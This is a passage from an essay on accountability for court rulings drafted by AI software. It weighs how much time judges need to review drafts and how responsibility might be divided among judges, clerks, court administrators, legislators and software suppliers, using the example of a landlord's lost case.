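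The comparison is less convincing for a judge who can refuse to sign. A plant operator in an emergency has minutes to act, while a federal judge has life tenure and can leave the drafts unsigned. Other judges are less free to do that. A California judge, for example, may not receive her salary while any case has been waiting more than 90 days for her decision. But she too is partly to blame if she signs 200 rulings a day without telling anyone that she can't read them.

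She could instead spend one minute on each of 180 drafts and 15 minutes on each of the other 20. That also takes 480 minutes, and she could answer for the 20 rulings she had examined. But somebody has to choose the 20. If the software picks the cases where its confidence is lowest, its high-confidence mistakes will end up among the 180.

The duty to read the underlying documents limits how many drafts a judge can approve. At 20 minutes a file, a judge can approve at most 24 a day. A court that adopts the rule should state its limit and record how long judges spend on each file. Otherwise, it could promise careful review while assigning judges more files than they can review carefully. England's judiciary has begun to look at this. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, its pilot projects have assessed how much human checking AI outputs need.

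### Who else could answer

The court could take responsibility as an institution. It chose the software, set the workload and decided how much testing to do, so it is the right body to explain those choices. It will also still exist after a judge retires or a supplier withdraws a model. In England, all oversight of AI tools in the judiciary will go through a central steering group, so people will have a body to question about them.

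However, the steering group could not tell the landlord why he lost, and neither could a chief judge who had not read his file. Making a chief judge answer for every ruling in her court could also threaten judicial independence, because she would want a say in how her colleagues decide.

The legislature could answer for authorizing the system. Legislators control how many judges there are, and they can explain why they preferred software to hiring more. Voters can remove them if the explanation is poor, though a dispute over one landlord's $1,100 is unlikely to affect an election. Legislators couldn't explain the ruling in his case, and most people would be alarmed if they tried, because courts are supposed to decide cases without instructions from politicians.

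A more promising approach divides responsibility by function. The supplier would answer for defects and testing, the administrators for buying the system and setting the workload, the clerk for the prompt and the uploaded files, and the judge for the result and its reasons. If the landlord asks why the file contains photographs of a different apartment, a log might show that the clerk uploaded them. If the model mixed up two files, the supplier may be able to find the fault.

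The danger is that everyone will blame someone else. MacKenzie (2025) warns in *AI in the Courts* that responsibility becomes diffuse when algorithms influence rulings, and notes that judicial discipline doesn't cover suppliers. The purchase contract could partly fix this by making the supplier pay a penalty if it doesn't answer the court's questions.

Gujarat's policy provides that no AI tool can reduce a judge's responsibility or take a share of it. That is right about the tool, but other people can also be responsible without reducing the judge's share. If a trucking company sets a schedule that drivers can meet only by speeding, the company and any driver who speeds are both to blame. Likewise, an administrator who assigns a judge 200 drafts a day should have to explain that decision, whatever happens to the judge who signs them.

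The landlord still needs one person who is obliged to explain the decision about the paint to him. The supplier and the administrators can't do that, and the clerk can't unless she worked through the case herself. The signing judge can if she considered the evidence and adopted the reasons as ones she would apply to the next landlord. If she had 2.4 minutes and never opened the photographs, she doesn't know why he lost. Another judge should then decide the case afresh and write her own reasons. The landlord still won't know why he lost the first time, but he will have a new ruling from a judge who can explain it.
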